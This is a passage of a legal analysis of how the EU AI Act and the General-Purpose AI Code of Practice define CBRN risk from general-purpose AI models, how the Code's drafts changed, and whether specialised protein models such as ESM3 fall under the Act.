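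The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the data, the computing power, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Carey notes that the Act does not specify how much weight each criterion carries. No criterion directly concerns weapons, so the Commission could consider CBRN test results only as part of the evaluations of a model's capabilities.

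Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

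This right to rebut supports Hacker and colleagues' view that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. If they were sufficient, a provider that admitted its model had them would have nothing left to argue. But one of their examples goes too far in suggesting that near-perfect guardrails might keep an advanced model out of the class. This conflicts with the Commission's position and with their own early draft, which disregards safeguards.

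A provider could not rebut the classification just by showing that its model is useless for CBRN purposes, because it has to rule out every systemic risk, including the risk of cyberattacks. The classification is not divided by type of risk, so a provider whose model is classified has to consider CBRN risk even if the model was classified for an unrelated reason.

### Military and national security uses

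Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if their sole purpose is military, defence or national security. The Act therefore still covers a hospital that uses an AI system to prepare for a chemical attack.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Article 2(1)(a), as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, which suggests that the exclusion does not cover models. If a defence ministry builds a military system on a commercial model, the system falls outside the Act, but the model's provider keeps its duties for the model. A model that a company develops solely for a member state's armed forces is a harder case, but it probably falls outside the Act too, because Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security.

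The exclusion probably does not let a provider ignore governments as potential attackers. A hostile state can use a commercial model as easily as a private group can, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from the model's use and does not limit them to certain users.

### The duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Under point (a), they must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. For CBRN risk, this means finding out how much help a determined person could get from the model. Because the tests must reflect the state of the art, a set of questions that was adequate in 2024 may not be in 2026.

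Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. The duty covers risks from the model's development, release and use. Providers must therefore consider weapons risk before release, because someone could steal or misuse the model during development.

Point (c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Cybersecurity bears directly on CBRN risk because someone who steals the model can run it without the provider's filters and monitoring.

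Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" risk but does not specify how far they must reduce it. A provider that cut its model's help to attackers by a tenth would have mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, and the article gives no figure the Commission could use to show that this was too little. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9(5) at least requires that the remaining risk be acceptable.

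### The role of codes of practice

Codes of practice are supposed to supply the missing detail by helping to identify the type and nature of systemic risks at Union level and describing how providers should assess and manage them (Article 56(2)). The measures for doing so must be proportionate and take account of severity and probability, the same two factors as in Article 3(2).

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. European standards organisations draw up these standards at the Commission's request. Complying with one has a stronger legal effect than following a code, because it gives the provider a presumption of conformity (current text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). Article 55(2) grants this presumption only for standards, although Hacker and colleagues write that signing and following the Code also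 brings it. A provider that follows neither an "approved" code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The word "approved" has become harder to interpret since July 2026. The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed this power in 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, so "approved" presumably means that the assessment was favourable. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office. It now gives an opinion, of which the Commission must take "utmost account".

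Carey objects to leaving so much to codes, because the companies that create the risks help draft the rules. He expects such rules to favour risks that engineers can measure and model, and sees evidence of this in drafts of the Code, which gave fundamental rights lower priority. This tendency is less of a concern for CBRN risk, since companies can at least test a model's knowledge and what people can do with its help. Their influence is more likely to show in how much help they consider acceptable.

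## November 2024 to July 2025: how the Code of Practice defines CBRN risk

The Code of Practice turns recital 110's list of concerns into a definition that companies can apply to a particular model. Its drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025 and changed the CBRN entry each time.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting divided the work among four groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake chaired governance. Companies, researchers and civil society organisations sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

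### Four versions of the CBRN entry

The Commission released the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The CBRN entry in that draft, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), covered "dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks, where dual-use science is knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. The entry listed weapons development, design, acquisition and use, restoring the comma between "design" and "acquisition" that recital 110 lacks. But it left out the recital's main idea, that a model can lower barriers to entry.

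The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the European Commission dates to 19 December, restored the reference to barriers. The entry now applied only where a model "significantly" lowered barriers for "malicious actors". The draft also dropped the reference to dual-use science and added a note that the entry was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research" and to beneficial applications.

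The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made the largest changes. It covered accidents as well as attacks, and models that increase the impact of a weapon as well as those that lower barriers. It also dropped the note on research.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025), required the increase in impact to be significant too. It added release and distribution to the listed activities and extended the entry from weapons to "related weapons or materials".

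| Text | Events | Barriers to entry | Impact | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | None named | Lowered | Not mentioned | Development, design, acquisition or use of weapons |
| November 2024 | Weapons attacks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The same four |
| December 2024 | Weapons attacks | Significantly lowered for malicious actors | Not mentioned | The same four |
| March 2025 | Attacks or accidents | Significantly lowered for malicious actors | Increased | The same four |
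| July 2025 | Attacks or accidents | Significantly lowered for malicious actors | Significantly increased | The same four plus release and distribution, for weapons or materials |

The chairs explained their changes in notes to the drafts, but only in general terms. In December they wrote that their main change to this part was to publish the considerations behind their choice of risks. In March they wrote that they had "refined and expanded" the descriptions. In their statement issued with the final Code, they discussed the Commission's next steps but not the CBRN wording.

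The reasons for particular words can therefore only be inferred. The March draft removed the note on research and added accidents to the definition, and the two changes are probably connected. Lawful laboratories have accidents, so a note protecting legitimate research would have made it unclear whether those accidents counted. The final Code instead addresses research in recital (f), which encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The recital concerns how a provider mitigates the risk and does not narrow the definition.

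### Which risks stayed on the compulsory list

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN risk, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The chairs presented the list as unfinished and asked what makes a risk systemic, which further risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

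The December draft merged automated AI research into a broader entry on loss of human oversight, which left five risks. The March draft removed discrimination. The final Code kept the other four: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

According to the *Third Draft*, the chairs wanted to focus the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They stressed that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but thought these were better addressed through other laws, including the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. Removing discrimination from the list fits Carey's complaint that codes favour risks engineers can measure.

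The chairs' reason has a basis in Article 3(65), but the article also requires that a risk can propagate at scale. Discrimination meets that condition far more obviously than CBRN risk does. If the chairs had given propagation as much weight as capability, there would have been a good case for keeping discrimination.

The final text is somewhat firmer on the omitted risks than the March draft. Every Signatory must compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. After analysing them, it may conclude that none is a systemic risk of its model. It cannot conclude this about CBRN risk, which is one of the four listed risks that do not go through this selection.

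CBRN risk was on the list in all four versions, and the *Second Draft* shows why it was an easy choice. The chairs considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether model providers could assess it and whether anyone had already assessed it. The first framework they cited was the G7's Hiroshima code, the source of recital 110's CBRN clause. The chairs dropped these practical considerations in March because they might change over time and depend on the company.

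The AI Office instead questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. In an information box in the second draft, it said the list might fit better in AI Office guidelines, because systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and needs a uniform interpretation for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, so a provider that does not sign has not promised to treat these four risks as identified.

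### The expected number of providers

The chairs wrote the Code for a small group of companies. In their first draft, they assumed there would be few models with systemic risk and few providers, and warned that larger numbers might require more tiers of duties. By March, information from the AI Office seemed to confirm the assumption. In their July statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they put the number at "only about 5-15 providers".

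They based this on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the most advanced models. They doubted that the computing threshold of 10^25 operations would keep the number of such models small, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest their classification, and using criteria other than computing power. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

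The number of providers covered affects whether a compulsory CBRN assessment is reasonable. A company with one of the world's most capable models should examine whether it could help someone develop or use a CBRN weapon. If the class included several hundred models, many providers would have to assess models that gave no more help than older ones anyone could download. But limiting the duties to frontier-specific risks would make it easier to argue that an older model's help no longer counts, even if that help was still dangerous.

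### Enabling attacks or accidents

The final entry defines CBRN risk as "risks from enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". This includes risks from models that lower barriers or increase impact.

The second sentence covers a model that significantly lowers a barrier, even if some people could already get over it. This rules out a strict reading of "enable" in its usual sense of "make possible", under which a model would enable an attack only if the attacker could not have carried it out without the model.

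The definition concerns risks and refers to "potential" impact, so it can apply even if no attack or accident has happened. A Signatory therefore cannot wait for one to happen, and the absence of past incidents does not show that its model poses no CBRN risk.

The word "accidents" goes beyond the CBRN clause of recital 110, which mentions no events and names only examples that concern weapons. An accident needs no attacker and might happen in a university laboratory or at a chemical plant whose staff relied on a model's advice. The March draft also required providers to consider misuse "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful" when developing risk scenarios. The final Code omits this wording from its measure on scenarios, but the wording helps explain what the chairs had in mind, since accidents often involve negligence.

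The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is "the minimum required", and its definitions also apply to grammatical variations such as "includes". A Signatory must therefore consider both barriers and impact, but CBRN risk is not limited to them. The December draft introduced the barriers with "This includes, for example", which made it less clear whether they were required. The March draft deleted "for example" and included the glossary definition.

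### Barriers for malicious actors

Recital 110 left open whose barriers matter, and the Code answers broadly. "Malicious" describes a person's intent, whatever their skill or employer, so the phrase covers an amateur acting alone, an organised group and a hostile government. The *First Draft* supports this reading because it named states, groups, individuals and autonomous AI agents as possible actors behind systemic risks in general, although later versions dropped that list.

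The chairs could have described the actor more precisely, as they did elsewhere in the Code. For the security of models, the glossary defines "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to one million euros. A company can test its defences against that description. The CBRN entry has no equivalent, so one Signatory could consider a beginner with no scientific training while another considers a graduate with years of laboratory experience.

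Each choice misses some cases. One model might greatly help the graduate but not the beginner, who cannot carry out its instructions, while another might save the beginner months by explaining elementary steps the graduate already knows. Because the definition refers to malicious actors in general, a Signatory should consider every type of actor that could plausibly benefit. Measure 2.2 allows this because it requires an "appropriate" number of risk scenarios and leaves the details to the Signatory. The March draft had required at least one scenario for each risk.

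### The potential impact achieved

The definition joins its barrier and impact clauses with "or", so a model that lowers no barriers can still meet it by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". This covers the specialist who could already obtain a weapon but could cause more harm with the model's help. Recital 110 mentions only barriers, so the impact clause is the Code's most important addition to it. The barrier and impact clauses roughly match probability and severity, the two parts of risk in Article 3(2).

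The March draft put "significantly" only before "lowering", so a small increase in impact could have met the definition. The July text requires a significant increase but sets no threshold for deaths, injuries or financial damage, although such figures are common in US state laws. Each Signatory has to decide how much risk is too much when it sets its own systemic risk tiers. Without a figure, a provider cannot stop its analysis once the predicted death toll falls just below a legal minimum, but the AI Office will also find it harder to show that a provider has drawn the line in the wrong place.

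The impact clause does not repeat "for malicious actors", so it can be read to cover a model that makes an accident worse, for example by encouraging a laboratory to work with far larger quantities of a dangerous material. The words "impact achieved" suggest instead that someone intended the impact. The difference has little practical importance because the entry's first sentence already covers accidents.

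### From design to use, and from weapons to materials

The entry lists design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. Recital 110 already covers all of these except release and distribution, which the Code does not define. Distribution probably means passing a weapon or material on to others. Release could mean either a deliberate act or the accidental escape of a material, even if nobody used it as a weapon.

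Significant help with one of the six listed activities should be enough to meet the definition, because Recital (i) of the Code calls for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A provider might argue that its model has to help with all six, since the list ends with "and", but that reading would exclude almost every realistic case.

The Code's extension to "related weapons or materials" explicitly covers help with dangerous materials that are not meant for a weapon. Recital 110 may cover such help only because of careless editing. A malicious actor who obtains a dangerous material is closer to an attack even if no weapon exists yet, and some materials can do harm without one.

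The change also fixed an error in the March draft, which had dropped "weapons" from "weapons attacks" but still ended with "such weapons", a phrase that no longer referred to anything. The final wording is broader, however, because many materials have ordinary uses in medicine, industry and research. A model that helps hospitals order radioactive sources is not a CBRN risk for that reason alone. The help has to benefit malicious actors to meet the barriers clause, and it has to contribute to enabling attacks or accidents to fall under the entry as a whole.

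### What counts as significant

The definition depends heavily on the word "significantly", but the Code does not say what it means or what to compare a model with. The choice of baseline can change the result completely. In an invented example, 100 beginners attempt a harmless test task that stands in for part of a dangerous one. Five succeed with no help, 20 with a search engine and a library, 35 with an older, less capable model, and 45 with either the new model or a competitor's latest model. The new model's uplift is therefore 40, 25, 10 or 0 successes, depending on the comparison.

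Under Recital (i), Signatories should resolve cases of doubt by interpreting Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk calls for a comparison with less advanced models, so the competitor's latest model is a poor baseline.

The other extreme, using a person with no help at all as the baseline, fits the definition of risk poorly. Real attackers have search engines and libraries, so a model raises the probability of an attack only if it gives them something more. The remaining baselines are existing non-AI sources, which give an uplift of 25 in the example, and less advanced models, which give 10.

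A provider that wants reliable results should report both figures. The comparison with less advanced models follows Article 3(65) more closely, but its baseline rises with every generation of models. The baseline of non-AI sources changes more slowly, so that comparison would show if several small increases had added up to a large one. Samwald and colleagues also list web searches, literature reviews and studies of other models on the market as ways to gather information on a risk, and a Signatory that has done this work will know what an attacker could find elsewhere.

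The entry has no exception for public information, whereas some US texts do. Under the Code, public availability still matters as evidence of how much a model lowers the barrier. A model that repeats an easily found page lowers it very little, but one that gathers scattered facts from hundreds of pages, corrects the errors and answers follow-up questions may lower it significantly, even if every fact was public.

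Significance also depends on the size of the potential harm, because recital (i) refers to both probability and severity. Suppose ten people are capable of each of two kinds of attack, and each capable person has a 1% chance per year of succeeding. The first attack would kill 50,000 people and the second would kill 5. If a model raises the number of people capable of the first attack from 10 to 12, it adds 2 × 0.01 × 50,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. If it raises the number capable of the second from 10 to 30, it adds 20 × 0.01 × 5 = 1. The first change is therefore more significant, even though it lowers the barrier to attack by less.

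No company can measure such numbers accurately, and nobody can ethically test whether volunteers would complete a real attack. Recital (g) therefore invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, so a Signatory cannot assume that a risk is low just because evidence is missing.

The recital's only specific instruction is that Signatories, when identifying systemic risks, should consider how adoption and research are likely to develop. This affects CBRN risk less than other risks because CBRN risk is already on the compulsory list. Precaution matters more later, when a Signatory analyses how large the risk is and decides whether to accept it.

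The AI Office could settle the baseline without a new Code, because recital (i) also requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Until it does, a provider has to choose a baseline and defend the choice.

### CBRN capability and CBRN risk

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists CBRN risk. Appendix 1.3.1 lists fourteen kinds of model capability that can be sources of systemic risk, meaning factors that might give rise to it alone or in combination with others. One of the fourteen covers CBRN capabilities and other capabilities for acquiring or spreading weapons.

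A model with expert knowledge of biology poses much more risk if anyone can download it than if its provider offers it only to twenty vetted hospitals. Its capability is the same in both cases, but public release lets more people misuse it and try to remove its safeguards. The Code therefore lists the release strategy, the number of users and the vulnerability of safeguards as further sources of risk. It also lists the balance between attack and defence, including the number, ability and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

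The first draft of the Code listed CBRN capabilities under the heading "Dangerous model capabilities". In December the chairs removed "dangerous", explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves and that many also enable beneficial uses. A model's good result on a biology test is therefore a reason for its provider to look more closely, but it does not prove that malicious actors can do more than before.

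Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of systemic risks. It separates three essential characteristics, taken from Article 3(65), from six contributing ones. CBRN risk fits most of the contributing characteristics well:

| Characteristic | How it applies to CBRN risk |
|---|---|
| Grows with capability | Better models can give more useful help |
| Grows with reach | More users include more people who might seek such help |
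| High velocity | Some attacks cause harm before anyone can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | An epidemic can overwhelm hospitals and disrupt other services |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Deaths are permanent, and contamination can last for years |
| Asymmetric impact | One person or a small group can harm a very large number of people |

Asymmetric impact is the most important characteristic for CBRN risk because it explains why a single user can matter. The harm from many products grows with the number of people who misuse them, so a provider could tolerate one abuser in ten million, but in the CBRN case that one person may account for nearly all of the expected harm. Asymmetric impact is also a partial answer to the objection that a lone attacker is too small a matter for a law on systemic risks.

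Appendix 1.4 lists all four CBRN categories as systemic risks, but one of the essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1 fits this list less well. The chairs wrote there that "said impact" can propagate, which favours the narrower reading of Article 3(65). Under that reading, most chemical and radiological attacks would not qualify as systemic risks.

Signatories must treat CBRN risk as identified whatever Appendix 1.2 implies, so the tension has no practical effect for them. A provider that has not signed the Code might cite the appendix's wording in its favour, but the Code cannot change the meaning of the Act.

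### What "specified" means

The Code calls the four risks in Appendix 1.4 "specified systemic risks". Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory identifies a model's systemic risks in two ways. It compiles a list of possible risks, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It also adds the four specified risks, so CBRN risk counts as identified for every model with systemic risk that a Signatory provides, before any testing.

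At the first stage, a Signatory therefore cannot leave out CBRN risk on the grounds that its model is for office work, that no user has ever asked about weapons, or that weaker models give similar help. It can still use these facts later, when it analyses how large the risk is. A model with almost no scientific knowledge may present very little CBRN risk, and the Signatory may say so. But it still has to develop at least one scenario of how the risk could materialise, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

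Recital (c) of the Code makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and under recital (a) a simpler method can be enough if it conclusively rules the risk out. Providers are also exempt from some requirements, such as independent external evaluations, for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one that meets certain conditions.

To rely on this relief, a Signatory must first identify the new model's risks and find no scenario materially different from the earlier model's. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must also be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. These conditions make it harder to release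 a series of slightly more capable models without a full assessment.

### Three hypothetical findings

Three hypothetical findings show how the elements work together. In each case, a Signatory has already identified CBRN risk under Measure 2.1, and the question is whether the finding is evidence of that risk.

In the first case, a provider's tests suggest that volunteers without scientific training get much further towards acquiring a dangerous material with the model than with a search engine. This falls under the barriers clause, which lists acquisition, covers materials as well as weapons, and does not require anyone to have planned an attack. It does not matter that the volunteers were not malicious if a malicious person could get the same help.

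The definition does not require a model to remove every barrier, so a finding that a model makes material easier to acquire counts even if other barriers remain. The provider's best counterargument is that almost no beginner could do anything harmful with the material. That affects the weight of the finding, which depends on how far the probability of an attack or accident has risen. If the remaining barrier stops nearly everyone, the provider may conclude that the risk is low, but it should recheck that conclusion when a later model lowers that barrier too.

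In the second case, the model does not make it easier for trained specialists to obtain a weapon, which they could already do, but experts reviewing the results estimate that it would greatly increase the potential harm of an attack. The Code's impact clause covers this finding exactly, whereas Recital 110's clause on barriers barely applies. The specialists could work for a private group or a government, since the definition excludes neither.

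The dispute would be about whether the increase is significant, and the Code does not say whether to measure it in relative or absolute terms. A rise in potential deaths from 10 to 100 would be tenfold but add only 90 deaths, while a rise from 10,000 to 11,000 would be 10% but add 1,000. Because recital (i) refers to the severity of harm, a provider could hardly dismiss 1,000 additional deaths as a small percentage.

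In the third, a lawful laboratory follows a model's advice and accidentally releases a dangerous material. The barriers clause does not apply because there is no malicious actor. The finding can still fall under the first sentence of the entry, which covers accidents, depending on whether the model enabled the accident. A model that only corrected the spelling in a laboratory report did not, but one that led staff to attempt work they could not otherwise have done probably did.

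A wrong answer is harder to classify, for example if the model gave the laboratory false information about how to store the material. The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate", meaning to invent plausible falsehoods, as a possible source of systemic risk. But weaker models make such mistakes too, and probably more often, so the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument is less convincing if people follow the model's advice because it is usually right, or if the model itself controls laboratory equipment.

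The scale of the accident also matters, because recital (i) requires Signatories to read the entry in light of the condition that a risk have a significant impact on the Union market. An accident that injures one technician involves a CBRN material but would not have that impact. The same mistake could be relevant if it might recur in hundreds of laboratories or if the next release could reach the public. The provider would separately have to consider whether the accident was a serious incident that it must report to the AI Office.

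## July 2025 to 2026: whether specialised biology models are covered

The Code's definition of CBRN risk and the Article 55 duty behind it apply only to general-purpose models. Some of the AI models most relevant to biology may not be general-purpose. Scientists use these models, which are trained on protein or DNA sequences, to predict a protein's shape or to design a new protein for a medicine. The same abilities might help someone make a biological agent more harmful.

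If a model that does nothing but biology is not general-purpose, the question of systemic risk never arises, however dangerous the model is.

### The Commission's criterion

Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence in a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no measure of either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an "indicative criterion". A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a hundredth of the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

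The Commission chose computing power because it combines a model's size and how much data it was trained on in one number that providers can easily estimate. It started from recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should be considered general. It then found that 10^23 operations is typical for a model of that size. It chose language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

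A protein model seems to fail the language half of the criterion, because it outputs a string of letters, each standing for one amino acid (a building block of proteins), and cannot answer a question in English. The Commission's examples of models outside the Act include one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems, even if its training used 10^24 operations.

The April 2025 draft, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), was more explicit about unusual models. It proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images, and added that other models might qualify if they were comparably general and capable. The final guidelines contain only a general exception, in paragraph 20. A model that misses the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality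 and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The exception also excludes some models that meet the criterion, such as one that only transcribes speech.

The criterion is only "indicative". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as "not an absolute rule" and says models will be assessed case by case. In the weather example, the Commission treats the lack of language or images as a sign that the model is not general-purpose, and its narrow set of tasks as confirmation. A biology model that could perform a wide range of tasks would lack that confirmation.

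### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

The designation criteria in Annex XIII are harder to reconcile with a focus on human language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* points out that the annex gives biological sequences as its example of a type of input and output. The legislature evidently had biology in mind when it wrote the annex.

This does not prove that legislators meant to cover models that handle only sequences. The Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose, and a chatbot that also reads DNA sequences would fit the annex. The example is better evidence that legislators regarded the ability to work with sequences as relevant to a model's risk.

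### Hopkins's argument for coverage

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) argues that the guidelines leave a dangerous gap. Chatbots may help more people attempt a biological attack, whereas specialised models could make an attack or a laboratory accident far more devastating. These two risks correspond to the barrier and impact clauses of the Code's CBRN entry, so on her account the guidelines omit the models that matter most for impact. Developers also often release such models openly. She worries that companies will reasonably conclude from the criterion that the Act does not apply to them, and leave out the safeguards.

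Hopkins proposes two ways for the AI Office to close the gap. First, it could clarify that "language" includes the languages of proteins and DNA, since the guidelines do not specify human language. A footnote that counts computer code as text gives this reading some support. But the Commission chose language because models can do such a wide range of things with it, which is not true of amino acid sequences. If any meaningful sequence of symbols were a language, a chess model that wrote down its moves would also qualify, yet the Commission lists chess models among those outside the Act.

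Her other proposal, to rely on the exception in paragraph 20, is more convincing because it does not require stretching the meaning of "language". She argues that a large protein model stores extensive biological knowledge and reasons across several properties of proteins. She adds that biology models combine well, because one model's output can become another's input. This last point helps her case less, because Article 3(63) lists integration into other systems as a condition separate from generality, so a narrow model that fits into many products is still narrow.

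The exception means that biology models, which Hopkins describes as "completely unregulated", may in fact be regulated. But a provider classifies its own model first, and one that reads the criterion and misses the exception will not contact the AI Office. Hopkins wants general guidance on biology models. She argues that individual decisions could treat similar models differently and miss those that nobody brings to the Office's attention.

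### ESM3 and the chain of steps to an attack

In their May 2026 paper, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues examine one family of protein models, ESM3, in detail. A user supplies what is known about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and the model fills in the rest. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe using ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known one.

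Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and conclude that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. A model can make a successful attack more likely without removing any step completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, and so a 0.8% chance of completing them all. If a model raises the chance at four steps to 60%, the overall chance doubles to 1.6%.

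The danger still depends on the other steps. If one of the remaining three had a 1% chance of success instead of 50%, the same help would raise the overall chance from about 0.016% to 0.032%. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines major obstacles, such as obtaining materials and laboratory access, into a single step. Their ratings are also subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, with no experiments to confirm them.

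Peppin and colleagues are more sceptical that current biological tools add much real-world risk. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), they call for analysis of the whole chain of risk, including skills, materials and laboratories. They would focus on models built or adapted for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", nearly the reverse of the Act's scope. They also note that the 2023 US executive order on AI set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A legislature can therefore cover such models explicitly without deciding whether they are general-purpose.

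The ESM3 paper concentrates on the smallest version, which anyone can download. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins, and filtered potentially harmful keywords. This version may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the ESM3 family's capabilities suggest.

### ESM3's training compute

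Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 exceeds the Commission's threshold tenfold, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. This appears to be a mistake, because Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version. Biohub's *ESM3*, a page introducing the model, also gives "over" 10^24 operations for the version with 98 billion parameters.

The training computation for the smaller versions can be roughly estimated with the Commission's formula, which counts six operations per parameter for each training token. If the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, went through its 771 billion tokens once, the formula gives 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11, or about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. If it received as much computation per parameter as the largest version, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^22. The table uses these two assumptions to calculate the ends of each estimated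 range.

| Version of ESM3 | Training operations | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, downloadable | 0.65–1.5 × 10^22 (estimate) | Probably not | No |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2–7.6 × 10^22 (estimate) | Probably not | No |
| 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 (reported) | Yes | No |

The correction weakens the paper's case about the downloadable version, which is its greatest safety concern. That version probably fails both halves of the Commission's criterion, while the largest version fails only the language half. Hopkins avoids this problem by using the largest version as her example. Even that version used only about a tenth of the computation needed for the presumption of high-impact capabilities, so its provider would probably have Article 55 duties only if the Commission designated the model.

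### What the ESM3 paper concludes

Qureshi and colleagues find the Act itself ambiguous. ESM3 clearly fits into many downstream systems, and even its smallest version has more than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. But recital 99 illustrates general-purpose models with text, audio, images and video, which suggests a much broader range of uses than protein design. The Act does not settle whether generality within one field is enough.

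In their view, the guidelines resolve this ambiguity by excluding biology models. They say ESM3 receives no human language at any stage, which is slightly too strong because users can prompt it with keywords describing a protein's function, though that is still far from conversing in a language. They conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated" by the Act as it stands. That is a fair reading of the criterion, but they do not discuss the exception in paragraph 20, so the legal position is more open than they suggest.

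They are clearer about what would be desirable, namely that providers of ESM3 and similar models should have to assess and mitigate the risk of misuse. They propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could revise the guidelines, for example by adding a test for generality within a specialised field.
- The legislature could amend Article 51 so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose.
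- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list biological models.

They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with revised guidelines. But to designate ESM3, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be far better than a chatbot at designing proteins, but it cannot do most of what a chatbot does. The Commission would therefore need to compare the models by their potential impact or within biology alone, and the reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII gives some support for doing so.

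### The case against inclusion

A model that works only with proteins is a specialised tool in the ordinary sense. The Commission gives weather models as an example of a narrow set of tasks, although they can forecast rain, wind and temperature. This weakens the argument that protein models should be covered because predicting structures, generating sequences and identifying functions are distinct tasks. The AI Office's draft went further and treated a model trained only on code as narrow, but the final guidelines omit that example.

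In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission supported the opposite view, accepting that a model can be general within a single modality if the modality is "flexible enough". Under this approach, the ordinary meaning still excludes a model that only predicts structures, but ESM3 is harder to classify.

Under the Act, a model must be general-purpose before it can be classified as presenting systemic risk, so a narrow biology model does not fall under the systemic-risk rules just because it is dangerous. Recital 110 and the Code show that the EU is concerned about biological weapons, but neither changes this requirement. This is the best reason to amend the Act rather than strain its interpretation, although an amendment would take much longer.

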